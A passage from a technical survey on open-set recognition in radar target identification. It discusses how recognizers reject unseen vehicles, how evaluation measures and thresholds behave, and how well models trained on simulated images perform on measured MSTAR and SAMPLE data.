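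Unknowns from another source can also be easy to reject for the wrong reason. Rozumnyi and colleagues warn that photographs collected separately may differ from the known ones in ways that a detector can use. In radar, a network might reject a simulated vehicle because it looks simulated, which would not help it reject a real one. Held-out classes from the same collection avoid this problem, but in MSTAR a recognizer could reject them because the ground around them is unfamiliar. Inkawhich's 64-pixel crops remove most of this risk. A tester who uses whole chips should repeat the test with the background masked.

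The easy sets still belong in the test, because a method can fail badly on them. Without the ship images, Inkawhich's classifier had an AUROC of 81.7% on held-out vehicles but 21.3% on noise, so it was usually more confident about noise than about a known vehicle.

Researchers also differ in how they decide which unknowns are hard. Vaze and colleagues sorted unknown classes by how similar in meaning they were to the known ones, and found that this similarity affected scores much more than the number of unknown classes did. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues instead grouped datasets into "near" and "far" unknowns by how well existing methods did on them. This is practical, but it guarantees that the near unknowns will look harder.

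### Classes that pretraining has already covered

A model pretrained on images of a class has already seen that class, even if its labels were withheld. No held-out MSTAR class is therefore unseen for the model from *SARATR-X*, and no held-out ATRNet-STAR class is unseen for Inkawhich's p3. His 2023 model was pretrained without MSTAR vehicles, so it is better suited to an MSTAR test.

Earlier exposure to the "unseen" vehicle could make rejection easier, because the network may already have features that distinguish it. Vaze and colleagues suspected this when a vision transformer rejected unknowns better than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Its pretraining data, a larger version of ImageNet, contained the supposedly unseen categories.

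Two studies that removed the overlap between pretraining data and unseen classes found only small effects. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024), which sorts images of unseen classes into new groups, reports that results changed only marginally when the pretraining data had no images of those classes. *OpenPatch* (2023), on three-dimensional shapes, reports slightly lower scores after removing all related classes and attributes most of the drop to having less pretraining data. Neither study used radar images. A tester could separate the effect of removing the overlap from the effect of having less data by pretraining one model without the held-out classes and another without an equal number of images of other classes.

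### What each measure leaves out

Every rejection method gives each image a familiarity score, and the recognizer answers "unknown" when the score is below a threshold. Four common measures summarize the results in different ways:

| Measure | Threshold | Counts wrong names | Changes with the share of unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | none | no | no |
| Unknowns accepted when 95% of knowns are accepted | one, fixed by the 95% | no | no |
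| Accuracy with "unknown" as an extra class | one, chosen by the tester | yes | yes |
| Curve of correct naming against false acceptance | all | yes | no |

AUROC, the probability that a known object has a higher score $s$ than an unknown one, counts each tie as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{known}}>s_{\text{unknown}})+\tfrac12\,P(s_{\text{known}}=s_{\text{unknown}}).$$

Suppose four known objects score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and three unknown ones score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The known object scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs of a known and an unknown object, so the AUROC is 83%. AUROC measures how well the scores separate the two groups, but it doesn't show whether the recognizer names the known objects correctly or how many errors occur at the threshold a user would choose.

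The second measure is the percentage of unknown objects accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones. It can differ sharply between tests with similar AUROC. Two of the photograph sets in Rozumnyi and colleagues' comparison had best AUROCs of 83.3% and 84.2%. The network accepted 48.2% of the unknowns in the first set and 65.0% in the second, despite the second set's slightly higher AUROC. Like AUROC, this measure doesn't show whether known objects are named correctly. It also describes only one threshold, so a user who can tolerate losing a fifth of the known objects would want the figure at 80% instead.

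The usual abbreviation for the second measure, FPR@95 (the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate), is ambiguous because papers differ on which objects count as positives. Rozumnyi and colleagues treat known objects as the positives, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat unknown objects as the positives, so their FPR@95 is the share of known objects rejected when 95% of unknown ones are rejected. Radar papers differ in the same way. Wang and colleagues count known vehicles as positives, while Flynn and colleagues count confusers. Swapping the labels leaves the AUROC unchanged but can change FPR@95 greatly.

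Accuracy with "unknown" as an extra class counts every kind of error, so it is closer to what a user experiences. Flynn and colleagues' best AUROC came from averaging 25 networks, each trained with 250 measured images as well as simulated ones. The averaged networks classified 92.2% of the mission targets correctly when there was nothing to reject. With confusers as an extra class, their accuracy was 74.0%, mainly because they misclassified many confusers as one of two targets.

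However, this accuracy depends heavily on the threshold. On Safaei and colleagues' visible images from all distances, their method and a plain softmax threshold had nearly equal AUROCs, 94.9% and 94.7%, but their accuracies with the extra class were 86.3% and 81.1%. Safaei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9 for their method but don't report the softmax threshold, so the 5-point gap in accuracy may come from the thresholds as much as from the methods.

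The curve of correct naming against false acceptance avoids having to choose. For each threshold $\delta$, it plots

$$\frac{\text{known objects with } s\ge\delta \text{ and the right name}}{\text{all known objects}}\quad\text{against}\quad\frac{\text{unknown objects with } s\ge\delta}{\text{all unknown objects}}.$$

If a recognizer accepts 95% of known objects, names 90% of those correctly and accepts 20% of unknown objects, one point on its curve is 85.5% correct naming at 20% false acceptance. When the threshold is low enough to accept every object, the curve reaches the ordinary closed-set accuracy. A user can choose a tolerable false-acceptance rate and read off how many known objects the recognizer would still name correctly. But the curve doesn't distinguish a rejected known object from a misnamed one, and it can hide a known class that the recognizer nearly always rejects.

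### When most objects are unknown

None of the measures directly answers the question a user faces when the recognizer gives a name, which is how likely the object is to be on the list at all. That depends on how common known objects are. If a share $\pi$ of all objects is known, and the recognizer accepts a share $t$ of known objects and $f$ of unknown ones, then the share of named objects that are really unknown is

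$$\frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Take a recognizer that accepts 95% of known objects and 20% of unknown ones, and show it 1,000 objects:

| | 100 known, 900 unknown | 500 known, 500 unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Known objects named | 95 | 475 |
| Unknown objects named | 180 | 100 |
| All objects named | 275 | 575 |
| Share of names given to unknown objects | 65% | 17% |

In the first case, about two-thirds of the names the recognizer gives are wrong because the object isn't on the list, not counting any known vehicles it misnames. The recognizer is the same in both cases.

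The AUROC is also the same. Suppose the score takes only two values, "accept" and "reject". In the first case there are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of a known and an unknown object. The known object wins 95 × 720 = 68,400 of them, and 20,700 are ties, so the AUROC is

$$\frac{68{,}400+10{,}350}{90{,}000}=87.5\%.$$

In the second case, the known object wins 190,000 of 250,000 pairs and ties in 57,500, which again gives an AUROC of 87.5%. A more detailed score would probably give a different AUROC, but that AUROC would also be the same for both mixes, because AUROC always compares one known object with one unknown object.

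Accuracy with the extra class does change between the two cases, but the change is not very helpful. If the recognizer correctly names every known object it accepts, its accuracy is 81.5% in the first case and 87.5% in the second. A program that always answered "unknown" would get 90% in the first case.

Benchmarks rarely mix known and unknown objects in realistic proportions. Shafaei and colleagues use half of each and leave other proportions to the user. A patrol over ordinary traffic would probably meet far more unlisted vehicles than listed ones. If only one object in ten is known, the recognizer can accept at most about 1.2% of unknowns if they are to stay below 10% of the objects it names. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' comparison, the network met that limit on plants but on none of the other sets.

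### Setting the threshold

The simplest safe way to set the rejection threshold uses only known objects. The tester scores known images that the network didn't train on and sets the threshold so that 95% of them score above it. Networks tend to score their training images too high, so using those would make the threshold too strict for new images. The true acceptance rate is still uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way with 400 images, and by about 6 with 50.

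In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues set a threshold in this way to reject 1% of known images. They trained their networks on simulated images of the ten SAMPLE vehicles with added noise. Four networks rejected 1.3% to 1.6% of further images of that kind, close to the target. They also rejected all photographs and noise images. But they rejected 16% to 32% of measured chips of the same vehicles, so a threshold chosen under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

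A threshold based only on known objects doesn't control how many unknowns are accepted. Mahdavi and Carvalho point out that information about the unknown classes is incomplete by definition. To balance wrongly rejected knowns against accepted unknowns, a tester needs some unknowns for tuning, and these must come from different classes than the test unknowns. Zhang and colleagues reserve separate classes for this and warn that tuning on the test unknowns gives overoptimistic results. Shafaei and colleagues set the threshold with one dataset of outliers, test on another, and average the results over all combinations.

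In-library confusers are a poor choice for setting the threshold if the network trained on them, because it has learned to give them low scores. A threshold that separates them from the targets may be too lenient for new confusers. A fourth group of classes, kept out of training and used only to set the threshold, would be better. MSTAR has few vehicles to spare for this, so the tester would have to rotate the vehicles in the fourth group as well.

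Flynn and colleagues choose the threshold that maximizes the share of confusers rejected minus the share of targets wrongly rejected. They don't mention separate data for choosing it. They set aside part of the training data for validation, but it contains no out-of-library confusers, and they don't say they used it to set the threshold. If they chose the threshold using the test results, including those for the confusers, the 74.0% accuracy is somewhat optimistic. The AUROC would be unaffected because it needs no threshold.

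Wang and colleagues leave a similar question open. They compared their method with five earlier ones, which they ran at fixed thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.50 without explaining the choices. OpenMax, one of the five, wrongly accepted 20.7% of unknowns at its threshold of 0.20. A stricter threshold would have lowered that figure but rejected more known vehicles, so the comparison doesn't show how well OpenMax could have done.

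Flynn and colleagues' rule also gives equal weight to the two error rates, which suits a test with equal numbers of known and unknown objects. Suppose one threshold accepts 95% of known objects and 20% of unknown ones, and a stricter one accepts 80% and 8%. The rule selects the first because the gap between its two acceptance rates is larger, at 75 points compared with 72. With 500 known and 500 unknown objects, the first threshold is the better choice, making 125 acceptance errors instead of 140. With 100 known and 900 unknown objects, the stricter threshold is better, making 92 errors instead of 185.

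## How well rejection works, and what changed conditions do to it

Radar recognizers can learn to reject noise and handwritten digits almost perfectly, but they are much worse at rejecting real vehicles that were absent from training. Changing the viewing angle makes rejection even harder, because known vehicles then look unfamiliar too.

### Scores from an ordinary network

The simplest rejection methods calculate a familiarity score from a trained network's output without changing the network. One score is the largest softmax probability. Vaze and colleagues instead recommend the highest class score before the softmax, because the softmax discards much of the information about how strongly the network responded.

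Inkawhich keeps the softmax but first divides every class score by a "temperature" $\tau$ of 100. When the scores are small compared with $\tau$, the largest share among $N$ classes is approximately

$$p_{\max}\approx\frac1N\left(1+\frac{s_{\max}-\bar s}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score. The method therefore ranks chips by how far the top class leads the average class. Ordinary softmax shares bunch up just below 100%, which hides most of the differences between strong leads.

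Distance methods use the network's features instead of its class scores. They take class averages $\mu_k$, as a prototypical network does, and measure how far a new chip lies from the nearest one:

$$u(x)=\min_k\lVert f(x)-\mu_k\rVert.$$

The larger the distance, the less familiar the chip.

Awais and colleagues compared these scores on three types of ship: cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. They left out one type at a time, trained small classifiers on the other two, and measured how well each score separated the missing type from those two. The table gives the AUROC of the best of six pretrained networks. The last column uses the distance to the average of all training ships, regardless of type.

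| Dataset | Missing type | Softmax confidence | Distance to nearest class average | Distance to overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUSAR-Ship | Cargo | 62.9% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| FUSAR-Ship | Fishing | 42.1% | 66.3% | 58.1% |
| FUSAR-Ship | Tanker | 42.5% | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| OpenSARShip | Cargo | 45.8% | 57.9% | 55.6% |
| OpenSARShip | Fishing | 75.0% | 82.9% | 83.7% |
| OpenSARShip | Tanker | 58.4% | 48.0% | 48.7% |

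When tankers are the unseen class, rejection by distance works very well on FUSAR-Ship but does slightly worse than chance on OpenSARShip. Awais and colleagues suggest that distance fails when the unseen class lies close to the known ones in feature space. A user can't check this in advance without images of the unseen class.

The scores in the table are also optimistic, because each comes from whichever of six networks did best on the test. A fourth method made ten predictions with random parts of the classifier switched off and measured how much the answers varied. Its scores stayed between 49% and 52%, which is unsurprising because only the small classifier varied and the features stayed the same.

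### Training on objects to reject

Other methods change the training so that unfamiliar objects get lower scores. Outlier exposure adds images of other objects and trains the network to divide its confidence equally among the known classes when it processes them. With $N$ known classes, it minimizes

$$L=\mathbb E_{\text{known}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log p_k(\tilde x)\Big].$$

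The first term is the usual classification error for a known chip $x$ of class $y$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is smallest when the recognizer gives each of the $N$ known classes an equal share, $1/N$, for an outlier $\tilde x$. With seven known classes, that share is about 14%.

In his 2023 study, Inkawhich set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and used the unlabelled chips from his pretraining, mostly of ships, as outliers, so the method required no extra data. The table gives AUROC with seven known MSTAR vehicles, without and with outlier exposure.

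| Unknown objects | 1 example, without | 1 example, with | 25 examples, without | 25 examples, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out MSTAR vehicles | 54.1% | 56.0% | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 44.8% | 87.9% | 52.5% | 87.2% |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 59.6% | 93.2% | 68.3% | 97.3% |
| Random noise | 42.1% | 98.5% | 21.3% | 99.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 15.1% | 94.1% | 22.2% | 95.8% |

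Outlier exposure fixes the most embarrassing failures, those on noise and digits, which Inkawhich could not explain.

The gain on held-out vehicles was much smaller, between 2 and 6 points at every number of examples he tested. A network can learn from ships to reject things that look nothing like an MSTAR vehicle, but ships contain little information about how one armoured vehicle differs from another. Adding examples of the known vehicles helped far more, raising the AUROC from 56.0% with one example per class to 84.0% with 25. Even at 84.0%, the network rated an unseen vehicle as more familiar than a known one in about one comparison in six.

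The results on simulated vehicles are harder to interpret because the outliers included some simulated civilian vehicles, so the network may have learned to recognize simulated images. The ground also seems to matter. With 25 examples, simulated vehicles were harder to reject on grass, where MSTAR's own vehicles stand, than on roads.

The method cost little accuracy on known vehicles. With 25 examples of each of the ten MSTAR vehicles, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 89.3%.

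#### Shrinking the features of confusers

Flynn and colleagues also trained their networks to give equal shares to confusers, but added a rule about the size of the features. Their method, called the Objectosphere loss, adds the penalty

$$\begin{cases}\max(\xi-\lVert z\rVert,\,0)^2 & \text{for a target,}\\[2pt] \lVert z\rVert^2 & \text{for a confuser,}\end{cases}$$

where $\lVert z\rVert$ is the length of the feature vector. The penalty pulls the features of confusers towards zero and pushes those of targets out to a length of at least $\xi$, which Flynn and colleagues set to 50. At test time, the length itself is the familiarity score. Unseen objects tend to activate a network's features weakly even after ordinary training, as Dietterich and Guyer found with photographs, so this training strengthens an existing tendency.

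#### Averaging several networks

Flynn and colleagues then trained 25 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and averaged both their feature lengths and their class scores. Averaging reduces the errors that the networks don't share. If each network's score has a variance of $\sigma^2$ and any two networks have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $M$ networks has a variance of

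$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

With 25 networks, the variance falls by almost half if the correlation is 0.5, but by only about 10% if it is 0.9.

The table compares networks trained only on simulated images with networks that also had 250 measured ones. All test images were measured.

| Networks | Measured training images | AUROC | Accuracy on targets alone | Accuracy with "unknown" as an extra class |
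|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 82.3% | 43.2% | 41.2% |
| 25, averaged | 0 | 79.7% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| 1 | 250 | 91.2% | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| 25, averaged | 250 | 95.2% | 92.2% | 74.0% |
| 25, combined by another network | 250 | 95.1% | 91.8% | 76.3% |

The 250 measured images raised a single network's AUROC by about 9 points, and averaging it with the 24 extra networks then added 4. Without measured images, averaging lowered every score. All 25 networks had learned from the same imperfect simulations, so they probably shared many errors, which averaging can't remove.

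Averaging improved overall accuracy by only 3 points, despite the high AUROC. Combining the 25 outputs with a small trained network improved accuracy slightly more but didn't improve the AUROC.

#### Reciprocal points and meta-learning

Reciprocal point learning gives each known class a learned point that represents everything outside that class. Training pushes the class's chips away from its point, so a chip close to every point is probably unknown. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition*, combined this with image filters modelled on radar scattering centres. With seven known MSTAR vehicles and three unknown ones, their method was 89.0% accurate, against 86.7% for rejection based on the highest class score. A network that named every known vehicle correctly and never rejected anything would get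 75.8% of the same 2,425 test chips right.

Xiao and colleagues credit reciprocal points with much of the improvement over their basic network, which scored 70.1%. But they also changed the filters, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. They tested only one set of unknown vehicles, and only under standard conditions.

Wang and colleagues' meta-learning method had the lowest reported error rates in these radar studies. After training on 100 images per class, their network accepted 97.9% of known MSTAR vehicles and 0.4% of unknown ones under standard conditions.

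### Whether better classifiers reject better

Vaze and colleagues argue that much of the progress in rejection has come from better ordinary classification. They trained a standard network on photographs for longer, with more varied altered copies of the images and other common improvements. Across six benchmarks, the average AUROC of softmax confidence rose from 79.0% to 92.8%. Using the highest class score before softmax instead raised it to 94.6%. Reciprocal point learning reached 94.5% with the same improvements, so it no longer had an advantage.

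They also found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC across several methods and datasets. That figure probably overstates the effect of accuracy, because some datasets are easier than others. Handwritten digits, for instance, are easy both to classify and to tell from unseen digits, so including them with harder datasets would produce a correlation even if improving a classifier did not improve rejection.

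The ImageNet results avoid this problem because they compare different networks on the same classes. The correlation was 0.88 for unseen classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both.

Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Better classifiers may come closer to this, which would make low confidence a more reliable warning. But calibration describes confidence on known classes and doesn't determine how a network responds to anything else.

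The ship study seems to contradict the claim. Of the six networks, SARDet100K was the most accurate on known ships in all six tests but had the best distance score in only one, as one would expect if accuracy and rejection were unrelated. Prithvi was the least accurate network in the ordinary FUSAR-Ship test but the best at rejecting tankers there.

However, the two studies used networks differently. Vaze and colleagues trained whole networks on the known classes, so better training could improve the features as well as the class scores. Awais and colleagues kept the pretrained features fixed, and their distance scores don't use the classifier, so a better classifier could not have improved those scores.

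Awais and colleagues also cite weaker evidence. Of the three tests on FUSAR-Ship, the one that left out tankers had the highest AUROC but the lowest balanced accuracy on known classes. However, each test left out a different class, and the AUROC is Prithvi's while the accuracy is SARDet100K's. Vaze and colleagues' claim is about better and worse classifiers tested on the same unknown classes.

Improving a weak classifier is therefore a sensible first step, which fits Inkawhich's finding that extra examples improved both accuracy and rejection. But accuracy is a poor way to choose between networks that already score 99% on MSTAR, and good accuracy doesn't guarantee good rejection. In Vaze and colleagues' test on bird species, a network with 86.2% accuracy had an AUROC of 79.3% on the unseen species most like the known ones.

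### Known vehicles that look unfamiliar

A familiarity score drops when an object is new, but it can also drop when a known object appears under new conditions. A test that covers both has four parts:

| | Same conditions as training | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Known class | correct name | correct name |
| Unseen class | "unknown" | "unknown" |

Ordinary rejection tests cover only the left column, and changed-condition tests usually cover only known classes. A recognizer could do well on both and still fail in use, because it might need a much higher threshold to reject unseen vehicles than to accept known vehicles from a new angle.

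To examine this conflict, Inkawhich trained a network at 17 degrees with outlier exposure, then compared its scores for three groups of MSTAR chips: known vehicles at 15 degrees, the same classes at 30 degrees, and held-out vehicles at 15 degrees. Known and held-out vehicles at 15 degrees were fairly easy to separate. But known vehicles at 30 degrees scored low, and their scores overlapped heavily with those of the held-out vehicles. A threshold that rejected most held-out vehicles would also reject most known vehicles at 30 degrees.

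He shows the overlap only as a plot. To illustrate the size of the problem, suppose familiarity scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Known vehicles average 2 at the familiar angle and 0.5 at the new one, and unseen vehicles average 0.

| Threshold set to accept | Known, familiar angle | Known, new angle | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of known vehicles at the familiar angle | 95% | 56% | 36% |
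| 95% of known vehicles at the new angle | over 99% | 95% | 87% |

For known vehicles, the AUROC is 92% at the familiar angle but 64% at the new one. Changing the threshold can't fix this because the scores overlap.

Inkawhich expects the conflict to be worse with fewer examples, because held-out vehicles are then harder to detect even at the familiar angle. Rainey and colleagues' tests on measured chips showed that simulated training data causes a similar problem.

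#### Comparing vehicles on the same flight

Inkawhich's comparison leaves out unseen vehicles at the new angle. Including them may matter more in practice, because an aircraft on one pass views all the vehicles below it at similar depression angles. The user then has to separate known from unseen vehicles at the new angle, where the unseen ones may also look less familiar than they did at 15 degrees. If both groups become less familiar by about the same amount, they remain equally easy to separate, and the user only has to lower the threshold.

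Setting that lower threshold requires some examples of known vehicles at the new angle, or a reliable estimate of how much their scores drop. The approach also fails if familiarity scores drop more for known vehicles than for unseen ones. That seems likely, because known vehicles start with higher scores, which can fall further.

Wang and colleagues' study provides some evidence on this missing case. They trained at 17 degrees and tested with a different depression angle and with different versions of the vehicles:

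| Test | Known accepted, 20 images per class | Unknown accepted, 20 images | Known accepted, 100 images | Unknown accepted, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.8% | 7.6% | 97.9% | 0.4% |
| New depression angle | 94.8% | 11.5% | 97.0% | 8.0% |
| Different versions | 89.9% | 4.5% | 94.6% | 0.9% |

With 100 training images per class, the network accepted nearly the same share of known vehicles at the new angle as under standard conditions, but 20 times the share of unknown ones. Extra training images also reduced false acceptance much less at the new angle, from 11.5% to 8.0%, compared with 7.6% to 0.4% under standard conditions.

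The rows don't compare the same vehicles, though. The percentages suggest that the standard test had 1,017 chips of four unknown vehicles, and that the best network accepted 4 of those chips. All five published rates for the new angle fit a set of 288 chips, of which the same network accepted 23. MSTAR has about that many chips of one vehicle at 30 degrees, so the new-angle test probably had only one unknown vehicle, which is weak evidence about unknown vehicles in general. The mix of known vehicles also differed, which may explain why the network trained on 20 images accepted more of the known vehicles at the new angle.

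The choice of vehicle probably doesn't explain the whole increase in false acceptance. Even if all 4 errors in the standard test came from this vehicle, they would be about 1.5% of its chips, compared with 8.0% at the new angle. The change of angle therefore seems to have made this vehicle harder to reject.

#### When rejecting a known vehicle is useful

Rejecting a known vehicle counts as an error in the four-part test, but it may be better than misnaming it. On ATRNet-STAR's new scenes and depression angles, even the best networks misname more than half of the vehicles. An "unknown" answer would send these vehicles to an analyst instead. For known vehicles under changed conditions, the test should therefore report separately the shares that the recognizer names correctly, misnames and rejects.

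Rejection helps here only if the recognizer gives lower scores to the vehicles it would misidentify. Awais and colleagues tested this on ship images from a different satellite than the training images. When the network Prithvi was trained on FUSAR-Ship and tested on OpenSARShip, the distance to the class averages separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 75.6%. ScaleMAE's AUROC was 35.1%, so its wrong answers tended to be closer to the class averages than its right ones. With training on OpenSARShip and testing on FUSAR-Ship, all six networks were between 45% and 58%.

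A recognizer can also mistake a known vehicle at a new angle for another known vehicle. In Shaya's partial-library experiment, networks gave most such vehicles the names of others that had training images at that angle. Shaya didn't measure the networks' confidence in these wrong names, but if it was high, a familiarity threshold would miss the errors. Shaya's proposed check on the collection angle uses separate information, so besides a name or "unknown", it could support a third answer, "known vehicles not covered at this angle".

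### What a recognizer can learn from known objects alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied whether any algorithm can learn to reject unknown objects when it trains only on known ones. They call the task learnable if the algorithm's error approaches the lowest its type of classifier can achieve as the training set grows, for every combination of known and unknown objects that the problem allows.

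If $\alpha$ is the share of unknown objects in use, a classifier $h$ has the overall error

$$R_\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)R_{\text{known}}(h)+\alpha R_{\text{unknown}}(h).$$

The training data contain no information about $\alpha$. Fang and colleagues prove that, when $\alpha$ is unknown, the task is learnable only if

$$\inf_h R_\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{known}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R_{\text{unknown}}(h)$$

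for every $\alpha$ below 1, where "inf" means the lowest error that any available classifier can approach. In other words, getting the best possible result on known objects must not require a worse result on unknown ones.

The condition generally fails when some known and unknown objects look the same. Suppose a blurry signature appears in 10% of images of known vehicles and 30% of images of unknown ones. If half of all objects are unknown, accepting that signature causes errors on 15% of objects and rejecting it causes errors on 5%, so the recognizer should reject it. If the training images are the same but only one object in ten is unknown, accepting it causes errors on 3% and rejecting it causes errors on 9%, so the recognizer should accept it.

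AUROC doesn't depend on $\alpha$, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for it. If one unseen vehicle resembled the known ones from the front and another resembled them from the side, the ranking of chips that works best against the first would not be best against the second.

The task can remain impossible even if known and unknown images never overlap. Fang and colleagues show this for classifiers of limited flexibility, which include most neural networks of a fixed size, when there are infinitely many possible images. They prove that, without overlap, fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible images is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but this offers little practical reassurance because a chip of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about $10^{9864}$ possible versions.

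Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened this negative result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They proved that a lack of overlap isn't enough, even with no limit on the classifier's flexibility and no fixed limit on the number of training examples. Unknown objects could still lie in the gaps between the examples, however many there are.

They also found conditions that make the task learnable. One is a known minimum distance $\tau$ between all known and all unknown objects. Their algorithm accepts an object only if, given the training data, it cannot be unknown, which here means it lies within $\tau$ of a training example. It never accepts an unknown object, and it rejects fewer known ones as the training examples cover more of the known classes. The task is also learnable if known and unknown objects don't overlap and the density of either group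 changes smoothly enough.

These results help explain why noise is easier to reject than an unseen armoured vehicle, since noise is much further from the known vehicles. They also support Fang and colleagues' advice not to expect one method to work everywhere.

Both papers assume that known objects encountered in use come from the same distribution as the training examples. A T-72 seen from a new angle breaks this assumption. If the new angle moves its features by more than the radius $\tau$, Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm rejects it, but a larger radius could accept unseen vehicles. One radius can work for both only if changed conditions move a known vehicle less than the distance to the nearest unseen one. This is unlikely for vehicles as similar as the BTR-60 and BTR-70 when the angle changes a lot. More training images from the old angle wouldn't help, but images from the new angle would,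 because they extend the region that the recognizer treats as known.

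## Recognizing a class that has no measured training images

A user may want a recognizer to deal with a vehicle that the radar has never imaged. That could mean rejecting the vehicle as unknown, naming it with the help of simulated images or a written description, or learning it after an analyst has labelled a few measured images. The recognizer has different information about the class in each case, so each ability needs its own test:

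| Ability | Information about the new class | Test | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting | none | new and known classes together | "unknown" |
| Naming without measured images | simulated images, a name or a description | measured images of the new class | its name |
| Learning from a few examples | a few labelled measured images | old and new classes together, after each addition | the right name for both |

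Even a recognizer that correctly rejects every new type of vehicle can't identify which type it is. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat rejecting unknown classes and learning new ones as separate research directions.

Researchers call the second ability zero-shot recognition. In the simplest test, the recognizer chooses only among new classes. *Learning Generalized Zero-Shot Learners for Open-Domain Image Geolocalization* (2023) defines a harder version, generalized zero-shot learning, in which the recognizer must choose among familiar classes as well. This is closer to real use, because new vehicles appear alongside known ones.

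### Training on simulated images

In the strictest test on SAMPLE, called K=0, a recognizer trains only on the dataset's simulated chips and is tested only on the measured ones. Inkawhich ran this test in 2025 with the four models from his few-shot experiments. The table gives balanced accuracy; random guessing would score 10%.

| Model | Nearest neighbour | Linear classifier | Small head | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
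|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 20.6% | 31.8% | 37.5% | 58.8% | 56.5% |
| SARATR-X | 48.3% | 67.5% | 81.1% | 84.9% | 89.0% |
| p1 | 59.5% | 46.0% | 54.5% | 67.9% | 72.4% |
| p3 | 72.9% | 74.1% | 71.6% | 79.3% | 78.5% |

Larger image models did only a little better than DINOv2. A 6.7-billion-weight version of its successor, DINOv3, reached 33.4% using nearest neighbour. Inkawhich's own 2023 radar model, with 11 million weights, reached 65.0%.

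#### Why DINOv2 sorted the chips by source

Inkawhich plotted DINOv2's features for all the chips. They formed two groups, one of simulated chips and one of measured chips, instead of a group for each of the ten vehicles. DINOv2 was trained on photographs, which did not teach it that the arrangement of a tank's bright points is important. Its features probably reflected the differences between simulated and measured chips more strongly. For example, Rainey and colleagues note that the simulated chips have more benign backgrounds.

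A simple model shows when this separation does harm. Let $c_k$ be the features of a simulated chip of vehicle $k$, and suppose that measuring the vehicle instead of simulating it shifts the features by $d$, whatever the vehicle. The squared distance from a measured chip of vehicle $k$ to a simulated chip of vehicle $j$ is then

$$\lVert c_k+d-c_j\rVert^2=\lVert c_k-c_j\rVert^2+2\,d\cdot(c_k-c_j)+\lVert d\rVert^2.$$

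The first term is smallest for the right vehicle, and the last is the same for every vehicle. The middle term favours whichever vehicle lies farthest in the direction of the shift, whatever the chip shows. If the shift is much larger than the differences between vehicles, the recognizer gives nearly every measured chip the same name. If the shift is at right angles to those differences, the middle term is zero and the shift causes no errors. A recognizer can therefore work even if its features still distinguish simulated chips from measured ones.

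After further pretraining on unlabelled radar images, DINOv2's features grouped the chips mainly by vehicle, and many simulated and measured chips of the same vehicle lay together. Adding SAMPLE's roughly 1,300 simulated chips to that pretraining didn't improve nearest-neighbour accuracy, which went from 59.5% to 57.9%. Adding the 68,091 ATRNet-STAR chips raised it to 72.9%, although they show different vehicles from SAMPLE's.

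#### Choosing a method without measured images

Training on simulated chips can make a model worse on measured ones. With p1, a trained linear classifier scored 13.5 points lower than nearest neighbour, probably because it relied on details that distinguish the vehicles only in simulation. A user with no measured images wouldn't notice, since the classifier could still do well on held-out simulated chips. The 89.0% is the best score from 20 combinations of model and method, and identifying that combination required the measured test scores.

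In Jang and colleagues' SAMPLE tests, an ordinary network trained on simulated chips reached 93.8%, so a high score doesn't require a large pretrained model. The set-ups may differ, but a gap of this size suggests the training procedure matters at least as much as the pretrained model.

#### Whether the vehicles were unseen

The simulated-only test withholds the labels of the measured chips, but a model may have learned from the chips themselves in pretraining. SARATR-X's pretraining included unlabelled MSTAR images, so its 89.0% is better read as a result without measured labels than one without measured images. The pretraining of p1 and p3 included neither MSTAR nor SAMPLE, so p3's 79.3% is the best score in the table from a model that had not seen measured images of the vehicles.

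SAMPLE is also an unusually easy case for simulation. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) notes that the dataset's azimuths run only from 10 to 80 degrees in both training and test, and that it has no variants of any vehicle. In the usual split, the 806 training pairs have depression angles of 14 to 16 degrees and the 539 test pairs have 17 degrees, so the viewing conditions hardly change. The dataset makers' computer models also matched the measured vehicles closely. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that a real user is unlikely to have such a match.

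A harder test would build the computer models without access to the measured vehicles. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026), in *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model*, describe one proposed method, in which Junyu Wang's group used a vision-language model to extract information about a target from optical images and a generative model to help build its 3D shape. The group then simulated radar images from the shape and adapted the recognizer to reduce the difference between simulated and measured images. Adaptation of this kind often uses unlabelled measured images, so the new vehicle is no longer unseen if those images include it.

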